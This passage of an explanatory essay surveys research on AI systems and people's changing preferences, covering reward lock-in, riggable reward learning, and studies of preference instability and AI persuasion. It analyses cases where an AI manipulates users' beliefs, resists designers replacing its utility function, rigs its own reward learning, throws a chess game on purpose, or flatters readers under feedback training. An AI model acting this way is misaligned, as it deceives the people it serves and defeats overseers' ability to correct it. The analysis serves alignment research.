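But the real-time reward is also a fixed utility function. The rule for adding up Bob's opinions stays the same even as his opinions change, so it always returns the same number for a given trajectory, which includes the changes in Bob.

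This is true of any rule for scoring trajectories, as Carroll and colleagues show by converting their model into an ordinary one with a single reward function. They expand each state to include the full history so far. The reward is then zero at every step except the last, when the AI receives the whole trajectory's score. Just as Shah's construction could fit any policy, a function over histories can represent any attitude to Bob, including "satisfy whatever he wants at the time".

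Whether a fixed utility function supports Armstrong's conclusion therefore depends on which evaluation it holds fixed. If the function assigns 10 to a house on the coast and 4 to the flat, the AI gains nothing by persuading the man to love his flat, and the conclusion holds. But if it assigns 10 to whichever home he most wants when he gets the keys, persuading him earns the AI the full 10, even though the function never changes.

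Making the wrong function permanent could make matters worse. Suppose Bob's AI maximises the real-time reward, and its designers notice what it is about to do to him and try to replace its function with the initial reward. According to the AI's present function, the next three steps are worth +100 if it keeps that function and +30 if it accepts the new one. The AI therefore has a reason to resist the correction, for the same reason that a maximiser protects its goals.

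### Lock-in

The initial reward looked good because Bob started with an opinion of conspiracy theories that most of us share. Suppose the AI meets him after he has become a conspiracy theorist. Every step is now scored by Influenced Bob's preferences, so showing him conspiracy theories for three steps scores +300 and doing nothing for three steps scores −300. The AI keeps showing him conspiracy theories, although he would return to his original self if it stopped.

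Now suppose Bob recovers by chance with one step left. The real-time reward would favour leaving him alone, because original Bob scores that at +10 and influence at −100. The initial reward would still favour influence, because influenced Bob scores it at +100. An AI maximising the initial reward would pull him back into beliefs he had just given up, based on preferences he no longer has.

Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. In general, lock-in means holding a person or society to earlier preferences that they would otherwise have revised. In their example, developers train a therapy chatbot on a man's evaluations from a time when he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot may encourage those patterns even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Asking him again every few months might not help, because under the chatbot's influence he may repeat that he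 wants to stay as he is.

Optimizing the initial reward can therefore protect people from an AI's influence or prevent them from growing out of a mistake. The calculation is the same in both cases, and whether we like the result depends on what we think of the person's starting point. Carroll and colleagues compare the initial reward with the real-time reward and six other objectives, some of which they designed to avoid lock-in.

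### Influence as a means to something else

Armstrong concludes only that the AI won't transform people *in order to satisfy their preferences*. It might still transform them for other reasons, because people act on their preferences, and their actions affect outcomes that the AI's utility function scores.

An AI that maximises a person's initial reward can still have reason to change that person's goals. Carroll and colleagues give an example, which they admit is rather implausible. Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so he drinks one. By his original standards, drinking one unit scores −1 a day and drinking two scores 0. The AI can frighten him about dehydration until he aims for three units and therefore drinks two. This achieves what the original Charlie wanted, but it changes his goal and makes him quite anxious. The new Charlie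 scores the result at −5 a day because of the anxiety and because he still misses his target.

An AI may also have a reason to prevent a change in a person's preferences. Carroll and colleagues describe a version of a cooperative cooking game in which players come to enjoy whatever task they do. One player cares about the team's score and about delivering finished dishes. While crossing the kitchen, this player could easily drop an onion into a pot. That would help the team, but the player would come to enjoy working with onions and would deliver fewer dishes later. An AI that maximises the player's initial reward therefore has a reason to block the way to the pot. The inequality for $U$ and $V$ applies here too, with the player's future self in place of the AI's future self.

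Sometimes an AI changes a person only as a by-product of pursuing its objective. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An AI that maximises his initial reward function encourages him to become a poet and to carry on. He turns out to hate the life, and his new reward function assigns −10 to each further step. His misery doesn't help the AI maximise the initial reward, but the AI can't give his earlier self what he wanted without causing it.

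These cases explain why Carroll and colleagues define an influence incentive so broadly. On their definition, an objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is best for that objective makes a person's cognitive states develop differently from how they would if the AI always did nothing. Even an objective that rewards an AI only for acting at random could therefore create one, if random behaviour happened to shift people's preferences. Tom Everitt and colleagues use a narrower definition, in which an AI has an incentive to control something only if controlling it could change how well the AI does. They would call the effect of the random behaviour a side effect.

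The narrower notion fits Armstrong's argument better, since he was writing about what an AI would *seek* to do. But it doesn't support the stronger claim that a fixed function leaves an AI with no reason to change people. Frightening Charlie is the AI's method, so the AI has an incentive to do it under either definition. To remove that reason, the function would have to score how people come to have their preferences, as well as whether they get what they originally wanted.

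### Learning the function while acting on it

Nobody has a finished utility function for human preferences, so an AI would probably have to learn one, perhaps while already acting on its best guess. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) warned that such an agent might manipulate the process that selects its values. In an online post, *Humans are not agents*, Armstrong imagines an AI that controls what someone will prefer just by choosing which of two philosophers they meet first.

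*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. The parent's answer becomes the child's goal. The banker's goal is easier to achieve, so the child gets a reward of 10 for adopting it and only 1 for adopting the doctor's. Whether this counts as learning depends on what the child already knows about the parents.

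| What the child knows in advance | Result of asking the mother | Result of asking the father | Type of learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Banker or doctor, 50% each | Banker or doctor, 50% each | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other | Banker or doctor, 50% each | Banker or doctor, 50% each | Unriggable but influenceable |
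| The mother will answer "banker" and the father "doctor" | Banker | Doctor | Riggable |

A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends only on facts about the world, so that the agent's actions can affect what it finds out but not what is true. After a history $h$, the probability it gives to a reward function $R$ has to take the form

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h),$$

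where $\mu$ ranges over the ways the world might be. If the parents agree, their shared opinion is a fact of this kind, and asking either parent reveals it. *Reward function learning: the value function*, an online introduction to this theory, compares such a process to looking up what is right on a read-only list.

A process is *riggable* if the agent can push the expected result in a direction of its choice. After each complete history, we take the average of the possible reward functions, weighted by their probabilities. The process is unriggable if the expected value of

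$$\sum_R P(R \mid h)\,R$$

is the same whatever policy the agent follows from any point onwards, and riggable otherwise. A child who knows that the parents disagree can pick a goal by picking a parent. Since 10 is more than 1, the child asks the mother.

Riggable learning can make an agent act against every goal it might end up with. Suppose asking the mother also costs 1 point, whichever goal the child adopts. The child still asks her, because $10 - 1 = 9$ is more than 1. But asking the father would have scored 10 instead of 9 on the banker's reward function, and 1 instead of 0 on the doctor's. The child has maximised expected value and still followed a dominated strategy. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable learning process never follows a dominated strategy when it maximises expected value.

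A riggable agent may also avoid learning. In one simulation, a robot could collect money, fetch a stethoscope or visit a parent first, and it lost 0.1 points for each move. Both parents were certain to answer "doctor" if asked. Until it asked, the robot gave each career a probability of one half, so it expected to score $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 10 - 0.1 = 4.9$ by going straight to the money. It learned to take the money without asking, which scored −0.1 under the correct reward function, the doctor's.

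Unriggable learning isn't always safe either. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an AI plays White or Black at chess, and the AI normally gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the reward, so that it gets the reward if its opponent wins. The chance that it will be rewarded for a White win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But the AI reverses the reward and then loses on purpose, because losing is much easier than winning.

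A few words in an instruction can determine whether an AI is able to influence its own goal. If we tell it to maximise whatever reward function somebody wrote and put in an envelope an hour ago, the goal is uninfluenceable. If we refer instead to whatever the envelope will contain an hour from now, the AI can put in instructions it wrote itself. Armstrong and colleagues suggest a third version, which refers to what somebody *would have* written in an hour's time if nobody had turned the AI on. The AI can still put a note in the envelope, but it can't learn from its own note what the other person would have written.

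Bob's case works the same way. Suppose an AI has to ask Bob at the end of the day what he wants and score all three steps by his answer. The day scores +30 if the AI leaves him alone and original Bob answers, but +300 if it shows him conspiracy theories at every step and influenced Bob answers. Telling the AI to find out what Bob wanted before it met him would make the process uninfluenceable. But it would not stop the AI from treating him as Charlie's AI treated Charlie, or prevent lock-in if Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when they met.

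An unriggable learning process would also be hard to correct. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a learning process people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable, because the AI can try to influence the modifications. To avoid this, designers have to decide before they switch the AI on what will count as evidence of what people want. If they decide badly, letting people fix the mistake later would make the process riggable.

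## Which of a person's changing preferences an AI should serve

Carroll and colleagues open their paper with the case of Alice, who has health problems and so asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Afterwards she tells it to forget that and order her some fast food. The assistant could respect her first request or her new one, and a stable utility function could favour either.

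In a second version of the story, the developers train the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. It learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly without guilt. She really is satisfied, but this outcome would have horrified her when she made her first request. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists this kind of case as a limit of the usual approach, because it's unclear what aligning an AI with a person means once that person's preferences change.

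An example with invented numbers makes the possible answers easier to compare. Alice is "careful" when she makes the first request and "relaxed" when she wants to drop it. Each day the assistant can refuse to order fast food, soothe her and order it, or do nothing. If it soothes her, she is relaxed the next day. Otherwise, she is careful.

| | Refuse fast food | Soothe and order | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
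| Careful Alice | +10 | −20 | 0 |
| Relaxed Alice | −20 | +20 | 0 |

Careful Alice wants the assistant to refuse every day, even on days when she is relaxed. Relaxed Alice wants it to soothe her every day. Carroll and colleagues call a situation like this *normatively ambiguous*, which means that no policy is best according to every evaluation the person could come to hold. If $\Theta$ is the set of cognitive states she could reach, no single policy $\pi$ maximises

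$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\Big] \quad\text{for every } \theta \in \Theta.$$

The two objectives from the previous section lead the assistant to treat Alice differently. Under the initial reward, careful Alice's preferences determine each day's score, so the assistant refuses. Under the real-time reward, five days of soothing score $-20 + 4 \times 20 = 60$ and five days of refusing score 50, so the assistant soothes her.

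### Six other rules

Carroll and colleagues compare six further objectives. The table gives the failures they identify, and the entries for Alice follow from the scores above.

| Objective | Who scores the AI's actions | What the AI does for Alice | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final reward | Alice as she is at the end | Soothes her and orders the food | Favours any influence that leaves her approving |
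| Natural shifts reward | Alice as she would have been that day if the AI had always done nothing | Refuses for as long as she would have stayed careful on her own | Can't help her do better than she would have alone, and may still influence her badly |
| Constrained real-time reward | Alice as she is each day, but the AI may not alter how her evaluations develop | Refuses if she would have stayed careful anyway | Often leaves the AI with nothing it may do |
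| Myopic reward | Alice as she is now, for the next step only | Follows her latest request | Ignores later harm, and makes the AI less capable |
| Privileged reward | One version of Alice, chosen by the designers | Whatever that version wants | Somebody has to choose, and the AI may still influence her badly |
| ParetoUD | Every version of Alice, each with a veto | Nothing | Often permits only inaction |

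The final reward gives an AI the most freedom to influence a person's preferences. Over three days, soothing Alice scores +60, because the relaxed Alice at the end approves of all of it, while refusing scores only +30. Even over a single day, soothing scores +20 and refusing +10. Carroll and colleagues think this resembles the standard way of training language models on human feedback, in which people compare answers after reading them. A model can then score higher by flattering its readers, sounding authoritative or hiding information.

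The natural shifts reward avoids this by scoring each step with the preferences Alice would have had without the AI. Those preferences may not be a good standard. If Alice would have gradually stopped caring about her health, the assistant has to start ordering fast food when that would have happened, even if a short conversation would have prevented the change. The objective also fails the reluctant poet from the previous section. He would have kept his ambition without the AI, so the objective scores every step by that ambition, and the AI pushes him into a life he hates.

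The constrained version forbids such pushing. It allows the assistant to refuse Alice's orders only because refusing leaves her as careful as she would have been anyway. Almost any conversation about food might change her mind a little, so an assistant following this rule strictly might have to say very little. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the best policy under this objective is to do nothing.

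A myopic AI can't plan to change Alice today for the sake of a higher score next week, but it can still change people. For example, a recommender system may offer clickbait because users like it at the time, and they then become disillusioned with its recommendations in general. It's also hard to tell whether a system really is myopic. In 2016 YouTube chose each video by predicting how long the user would keep watching in that session, which depends on everything the user sees next. Carroll and colleagues show that if engineers keep deploying and retraining such a system, and its predictions are accurate enough, it ends up with the same policy as a system that plans for the whole session.

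Under the privileged reward, the assistant refuses if its designers choose careful Alice's preferences and soothes her if they choose relaxed Alice's. The designers could also choose the preferences of an Alice who will never exist, such as one who knows all the medical facts and has thought everything through, but they would need to know what she would want.

Carroll and colleagues designed ParetoUD to avoid this choice. The "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability, which requires that every version of the person rate the AI's policy at least as highly as inaction. Among the policies that pass, the AI picks one that it can't improve for one version of the person without making it worse for another. Suppose the assistant refuses on $r$ days and soothes on $s$ days. Careful Alice accepts this only if $10r - 20s \ge 0$, so $r$ must be at least twice $s$. Relaxed Alice accepts it only if $-20r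 + 20s \ge 0$, so $s$ must be at least as large as $r$. Both conditions hold only when $r = s = 0$, so the assistant does nothing.

ParetoUD works much like Wentworth's committee of subagents, with a person's possible selves as the members. The AI can act on whatever they agree on. Carroll and colleagues imagine Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The present Taylor, the future cook and the future teacher all think staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the AI may push Taylor towards either career, though ParetoUD doesn't determine which.

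### Adding Alice's state of mind to the description

We could try to solve this problem by including Alice's state of mind in the description of the world and using a single reward function that depends on it. Fast food would then count as good when she is relaxed and bad when she is careful.

But on the day the assistant first soothes her, Alice is careful in the morning and relaxed by night. The reward function has to score that day at −20, +20 or something in between. Always using her state of mind at the start of the day amounts to choosing the real-time reward, with all its problems. If we don't pick a rule, we still haven't decided how to score the day. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the richer description doesn't settle whose evaluation should count.

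Scoring each action by the preferences the person has at the time can produce results that no version of the person wants. In one example, a person scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0 before the AI influences them, and inaction at 25 and influence at 20 afterwards. Both versions would rather the AI did nothing. Over three steps, doing nothing scores $5 + 5 + 5 = 15$, but influencing the person twice and then stopping scores $0 + 20 + 25 = 45$. The AI influences the person against the wishes of both versions because the influenced version scores both actions higher.

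The AI might have helped the influenced person by making them happier, as a defender of the real-time reward could argue, but this requires the two sets of numbers to be on the same scale. Carroll and colleagues think the AI should respect the person's wishes when every version of the person agrees, which seems right if we know only how each version rates the options.

### Past desires and future approval

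Philosophers have long discussed the same problem for people making their own decisions. Parfit, who devised the reluctant poet example, also discussed someone who always wanted to be a poet and then changed their mind. Pettigrew (2018) gives a similar case in *Choosing for Changing Selves*. For years Blandine wanted to be a musician in a band, but she has lost interest and now wants to study particle physics. On the same day, friends invite her to join their new band and a university offers her a place.

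If a woman once wanted to join a band but no longer does, few people would advise her to join because she used to want to. This is good evidence that a desire counts for less after the person has dropped it. An AI that had learned her reward function years ago and still maximised it would advise her to join anyway.

Alice's first request is different because it was about what should happen if she changed her mind. It resembles Pettigrew's example of Fernando, whose pension scheme offers him a binding option to donate 10% of his payments to effective charities once he retires. Fernando would like to do it, but he knows that by then he will prefer to give the money to his children. If earlier wishes never counted against later ones, there would be no point in making binding decisions.

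How much an earlier wish counts may also depend on what makes someone the same person over time. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, argued that different views of personal identity support different moral claims. Most of us assume that any future person is either us or someone else. On that view, relaxed Alice is the same person who made the request, so she can withdraw it. If identity is instead a matter of degree, her fast food partly harms someone else, the older Alice who will live with the consequences, and the assistant has a better reason to refuse. Parfit also doubted that anyone could judge a life from outside time, since every evaluation is made at some particular moment.

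A person's future approval is no safer as a guide. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience personally transformative if it changes what we value, as becoming a parent often does. Carroll and colleagues read her as arguing that there is no rational basis for choosing to have such an experience. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein also raised a problem for a test of "nudges", which steer people by changing how a choice is presented while leaving all the options open. The test, which Sunstein had proposed with the economist Richard Thaler, is whether people who have been nudged judge themselves better off afterwards.

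*Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) describes someone who wants to remain child-free but whom the government nudges into adopting. They bond with the child, their values change, and they are glad of the nudge. The nudge passes the test even though the government changed the person's goals without their agreement, and the final reward has the same flaw.

Pettigrew thinks that the obvious repair, asking people both before and after, also fails. ParetoUD does roughly this with every possible self. Pettigrew points to cases of a kind that *Prudence for changing selves* (Bykvist, 2006) discusses. Suppose you know that marrying would make you wish you were single, and that staying single would make you wish you had married. You would regret either choice, so a friend who needed your approval afterwards couldn't recommend either one.

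### Weighing the selves

Pettigrew's own answer is a compromise. He suggests that, when making such a decision, Pettigrew should treat himself as a collective of past, present and future selves with different values. If self $i$ gives an outcome $o$ the utility $u_i(o)$ and has the weight $w_i$, the utility of the outcome for the whole collective is

$$U(o) = \sum_i w_i\,u_i(o), \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1.$$

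We can apply this to Alice at the moment when she asks for fast food. To keep the sum small, leave out her future selves. Let $w$ be the weight of her past, careful self and $1 - w$ the weight of her present, relaxed self. Then

$$U(\text{refuse}) = 10w - 20(1-w) = 30w - 20,$$

$$U(\text{soothe and order}) = -20w + 20(1-w) = 20 - 40w,$$

and doing nothing scores 0. If $w$ is 0.4, refusing scores −8 and ordering scores +4, so the assistant orders the food. If $w$ is 0.6, both score below 0 and it does nothing. If $w$ is 0.7, refusing scores +1 and the assistant refuses. Nothing about either Alice's preferences has changed between these cases.

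The sum also needs both selves' utilities to be on a common scale, just as it would for two different people. Doubling all of relaxed Alice's scores doesn't change her preferences, but it can change what the assistant does. With $w$ at 0.7, refusing now scores $7 - 12 = -5$ and ordering scores $-14 + 12 = -2$, so the assistant does nothing instead of refusing.

Pettigrew devotes the second half of his book to the weights, including how much the past should count and whether nearer selves should count more. Carroll and colleagues think his framework is a significant step forward, though Paul wasn't convinced by it. They worry that a person who reassesses the weights at every decision may make plans and then abandon them. They also doubt that the weights are separate from the utilities. When original Bob scores conspiracy theories at −100, he has presumably already considered how much his future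 self might enjoy them, so a separate weight for that self could count the same consideration twice.

An AI assistant could influence the weights, which is less of a problem when people decide for themselves. If it learns the weights by asking Alice, she will probably give her relaxed self more weight when she is relaxed. The assistant could then score better by soothing her before it asks.

### One structure, two stories

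Perhaps an AI should serve a changed preference only if the change was legitimate, and perhaps we can judge legitimacy by what caused the change. On this view, Bob's enthusiasm for conspiracy theories shouldn't count, because an AI caused it by showing them to him.

Carroll and colleagues test our intuitions with a second story, in which Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which energises her, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. Tired Diana scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. Energised Diana scores a nudge at +100 and being left alone at −100, and she wants the AI to nudge her even when she is tired.

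Diana's scores are the same as Bob's, and the AI's actions change her just as they change him. A rule based only on the scores and the effects of each action therefore has to treat the two alike. Over three or more steps, the real-time reward favours influencing both. The initial reward favours leaving both alone if Bob starts as his original self and Diana starts tired. Yet many people would leave Bob alone and nudge Diana. Carroll and colleagues don't insist on the nudge, since it may be paternalistic and Diana may have good reasons for not wanting to be bothered.

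Asking only who caused the change doesn't distinguish the two cases either, because in both an AI changes someone who doesn't want it to at the time. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, notes that our values can change because of outside forces, from within, or with no specific catalyst. We couldn't trust every change that an AI didn't cause, though. For example, if Bob's brother had introduced him to the same conspiracy theories, Bob would be no better off. And if we rejected every change that an AI caused, we would have to reject those caused by educational assistants and therapy chatbots that work as they should.

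Asking *how* the AI changes someone is more promising. Conspiracy theories give Bob false beliefs, whereas a workout doesn't deceive Diana. This probably explains much of our reaction, but deception isn't the only objectionable method. Alice's assistant could soothe her using only true statements, such as that one burger will do her little harm, and leave out the ones that would worry her. We might therefore accept only changes that come from a fair presentation of reasons. That would exclude Alice's assistant, but it might also exclude Diana's trainer, because her preferences change when she starts exercising, not when she hears a good argument.

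Another possible reply is that the model is incomplete, and that Bob's and Diana's numbers would differ if they included everything that matters. Carroll and colleagues grant that the result partly depends on this. But designers would have to get the missing information from people, and Bob, who was influenced, may well report as much enthusiasm as Diana, who was energised. Designers can write a separate rule for each of two short stories, but a social media system may affect its users' hobbies, travel plans and politics at once, so its designers would need a general rule for changes whose legitimacy people dispute.

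## How stable human preferences are

Alice and Bob have exact preferences that switch at a known moment. Real people's preferences are less exact, and it is harder to tell when they have changed. An office worker who is asked on Monday whether she would rather have a pay rise or a shorter week may give the opposite answer on Friday. She may have misread the question on Friday, or Monday's question may have mentioned her mortgage. It's also possible that a bad week convinced her that she wants the time, and that she'll still want it next year.

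Somebody fitting a utility function to her answers should treat these cases differently. Misreadings tend to cancel out if we ask often enough, but the effect of mentioning a mortgage won't as long as we keep mentioning it. If she has changed her mind for good, the function fitted to Monday's answers is out of date. Psychologists and economists have found evidence of all of these, though a single experiment can rarely tell them apart.

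### Choices that go in circles

In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky set out to produce circular choices in the laboratory, using five gambles in which the prize falls as the chance of winning rises.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | \$5.00 | \$1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | \$4.75 | \$1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | \$4.50 | \$1.69 |
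| d | 10/24 | \$4.25 | \$1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | \$4.00 | \$1.83 |

He showed the chances as black sectors on a disc, so nobody could calculate the gambles' average payoffs exactly. He expected some people to ignore the small difference in chances between neighbouring gambles and take the bigger prize, but to notice the large difference between a and e and choose e. After a preliminary test of 18 Harvard undergraduates, he kept the eight who showed signs of this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each of them chose between every pair of gambles 20 times.

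One student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose a over e only 15% of the time. If we count the gamble a student chose more often as the one they preferred, six of the eight students had circular preferences, and chance was an unlikely explanation for five of these cases by Tversky's statistical test. In an interview afterwards, another student described the method quite accurately. When asked whether it might lead to circular preferences, the student replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

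Tversky tested whether he could produce reliable circular preferences. His result doesn't show how common they are, because he picked students who were likely to have them. When he tried the same gambles on 36 new students, 13 showed the pattern. Only 6 did when he made the differences in the chances of winning larger.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that even a circle of this kind needn't involve circular preferences. They imagine an academic adviser who meets her student three times a week, always at whichever place on offer is closest to where she has been teaching. From closest to farthest, the order is alumni centre, library, coffee shop on Mondays; library, coffee shop, alumni centre on Wednesdays; and coffee shop, alumni centre, library on Fridays. Over many weeks she chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the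 coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two thirds of the time, even though her ranking on any given day contains no circle.

Rankings that vary still restrict what a person can do. Let $P_{xy}$ be the share of occasions on which she chooses $x$ over $y$. Whenever she ranks $x$ above $y$ and $y$ above $z$, she also ranks $x$ above $z$, so

$$P_{xy} + P_{yz} - P_{xz} \le 1.$$

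Someone who chooses A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time must choose A over C at least 80% of the time, however often their ranking changes.

The choices of Tversky's student break this rule. The student chose a over c 70% of the time, c over e 60%, and a over e 15%, and $0.70 + 0.60 - 0.15 = 1.15$. But each percentage comes from only 20 choices, so the result has a standard error of about 0.17 and is weak evidence of a violation on its own. Regenwetter and colleagues reexamined Tversky's data along with more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and concluded that violations occur about as often as a statistical test would report them by chance. According to *Risky decision making*, a later paper on the same dispute, several attempts to repeat Tversky's experiment failed to find his pattern.

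This supports transitivity but is less favorable to the idea of one utility function per person. The adviser needs a different ranking for each day of the week. A single function could cover all three days if it included where she had been teaching, much as we could make sense of Maurice's holiday choices by splitting his options. For most people, nobody knows which circumstances the function would need to include.

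### Shopping with small mistakes

Syngjoo Choi and colleagues (2014) gave 25 budget problems to each of 1,182 adults from a panel of Dutch households to test how consistent their choices were. In each problem, participants divided a budget between two accounts at given prices, knowing they would receive the contents of one account, with each equally likely. The researchers then checked the choices against the generalised axiom of revealed preference, the test that the shopper at the fruit stall failed.

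Few people pass such a test perfectly, so it helps to measure how badly they fail. Suppose we count a purchase as revealing a preference only when

$$e\,(p^t \cdot x^t) \ge p^t \cdot x^s,$$

where $e$ is a number between 0 and 1. At $e = 1$ this is the ordinary test. Lowering $e$ ignores small savings, and a person's score is roughly the highest $e$ at which their violations disappear. The shopper spent \$5 on both days when the other basket would have cost \$4, so her score is $4/5 = 0.8$.

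The Dutch participants averaged about 0.88, which means one stable function would fit a typical person's choices if we allowed for inconsistencies worth up to about 12% of the budget. Scores varied widely, and a score one standard deviation higher went with 15–19% more household wealth. This makes it plausible that many of the inconsistencies were mistakes, which people who handle money well make less often. But the problems all had the same format, so the result doesn't show whether the same people would be consistent across different kinds of question.

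### When the question changes the answer

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic compared two ways of asking people about the same gambles. One pair was a safe bet, with a 99% chance of winning \$4 and a 1% chance of losing \$1, and a long shot, with a 33% chance of winning \$16 and a 67% chance of losing \$2. Both are worth a little under \$4 on average. People often took the safe bet when they had to choose between the two, but many put a higher price on the long shot when they had to name a price for each.

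No utility function fits both answers. Choosing the safe bet implies $u(\text{safe}) > u(\text{long shot})$. But a person's price for a bet is the amount of money they find exactly as good as the bet, so if more money is better, pricing the long shot higher implies $u(\text{long shot}) > u(\text{safe})$. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 participants (73%) priced the long shot higher every time they had chosen the safe bet.

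Few people made the opposite reversal, choosing the long shot and then putting a higher price on the safe bet. If people had simply been careless, this would have been common too. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among gamblers playing for real money in a Las Vegas casino. It also persisted when the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to eliminate it with better incentives and more careful controls.

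A likely explanation is that people asked to name a price start from the largest dollar amount they see, \$16, and don't adjust far enough down. Repeating the question won't remove this effect. A designer who collected a million answers would still conclude that people prefer the long shot if the answers were prices, and the opposite if they were choices.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, use many results to argue that preferences are *constructed*, meaning that people form them partly while choosing, acting and answering questions. For example, people view a medical treatment more favourably when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, even though the probabilities are identical. The order of questions in a survey can also affect people's answers.

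In 2012 Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg used a magic trick to test whether moral opinions are open to such effects, as prices for gambles are. They gave 160 people a paper survey about moral principles and current controversies. As a participant turned the pages, glue on the back of the clipboard removed a slip of paper and exposed new wording for two statements. Someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor email now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted. The researchers then asked participants to read some of their answers aloud and explain them.

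Participants missed most of the reversals, and 69% missed at least one of the two. Many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had marked a few minutes earlier. This doesn't prove they had no opinion to begin with, since some may have misremembered their answers or trusted what was on the paper more than their memory.

Strandberg and colleagues (2018) tested whether the false answers had a lasting effect, this time with political issues. In two experiments with 140 and 232 people, participants rated the same issues again later in the session and a week afterwards. Their opinions had moved towards the false answers, and the change was considerably larger among people who had been asked to argue for those answers. So explaining a position can help to create it, at least for a week. An AI assistant that asks users to justify their preferences could therefore change those preferences if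 it misstates their earlier answers.

### The same question later

The economists Yating Chuang and Laura Schechter (2015) reviewed the evidence on how stable people's attitudes to risk, waiting and other people are over time, and added results from villagers in Paraguay whom researchers had followed for several years from 2002. In experiments with money, such as choosing a bet or sharing a sum with a neighbour, villagers' choices in one year did not predict their choices years later very well. Their answers to survey questions about social preferences, such as trust, were more stable.

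A weak correlation doesn't by itself mean that people changed, because a noisy measurement correlates weakly with itself. If only a share $r$ of the variation in a measure reflects real differences between people, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their real preferences at two times, the correlation we observe is about

$$r \times \rho.$$

If a measure's reliability $r$ is 0.4, two measurements of a perfectly stable preference would have a correlation of only 0.4. A single bet with real money is a natural way to measure attitudes to risk, but one answer on one day can be a noisy measure of them.

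Studies find much more stability in basic values, which are broad priorities such as security, achievement and benevolence. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz and others have measured these values in many countries. Taciano Milfont, Petar Milojev and Chris Sibley (2016) followed nearly 4,000 New Zealand adults for three years and found that people mostly kept their positions relative to one another. For example, someone who cared more about security than most people at the start usually still did at the end.

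People can keep the same positions relative to one another while everyone's values change, and over longer periods values do shift. Kanwal and Tran cite research linking generational differences in values to economic security in youth, and other research finding that older people give more weight to close relationships. Questionnaires about values average the answers to several general questions, which removes some of the noise that affects a single bet. Part of the gap between steady values and unsteady choices may therefore come from how researchers measure them.

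Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, tried to separate noise from change directly. They asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Eight facts described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. The researchers analysed the 404 of 1,410 participants who gave valid answers in at least three of the five planned sessions. Sessions were about two days apart on average, and each had 60 comparisons. Six of these appeared twice in every session, shuffled so that people wouldn't recognise them.

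On average, people departed from their usual answer to a repeated comparison 6–20% of the time, depending on the comparison. Someone answering by coin toss would depart from their usual answer about 38% of the time over ten repetitions, rather than 50%, because the more frequent answer counts as the usual one. The participants were much more consistent than that, even though these were hard moral questions that most of them had probably never considered.

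People changed their answers more often on comparisons they found difficult. Keswani and colleagues take this as a sign that the changes weren't just random noise. That seems too quick, since a little noise can reverse a close decision but not an easy one. Their better evidence comes from fitting a separate model to each person's answers in each session. The models agreed less the further apart the sessions were, which pure noise wouldn't produce. The trend was slight, though (rank correlation −0.12), so the passing of time accounts for only a little of the disagreement.

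Some participants also relied on fewer facts as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case an AI should follow their later answers. Or they may have got tired, in which case it should follow the earlier ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which happened.

This instability limits how well a fitted model can predict a person's answers. The researchers trained small neural networks on individual participants' answers and tested them on answers held back from training. One type of network was wrong 16 percentage points more often for the 153 least steady participants than for the 147 steadiest. For the least steady group, the network's error rate generally rose as time passed after training.

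### How far an AI can move people

Unlike the kidney study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of deliberate attempts to change people's minds. It randomly matched participants with an AI system or a human persuader for a typed conversation about one of ten UK policies. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes, and participants rated their agreement with the policy from 0 to 100 before and after. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

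The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They helped choose the policies, could spend several paid hours on research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Relative to the comparison group, they moved people 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved people 4.6 points further. Of the participants who had opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to the groups of human persuaders.

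The AI systems seem to have outperformed the debaters by making so many factual claims. They made about 37 per conversation. When the researchers forced them to write as slowly and briefly as the debaters, the number fell to about 12, and the systems did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

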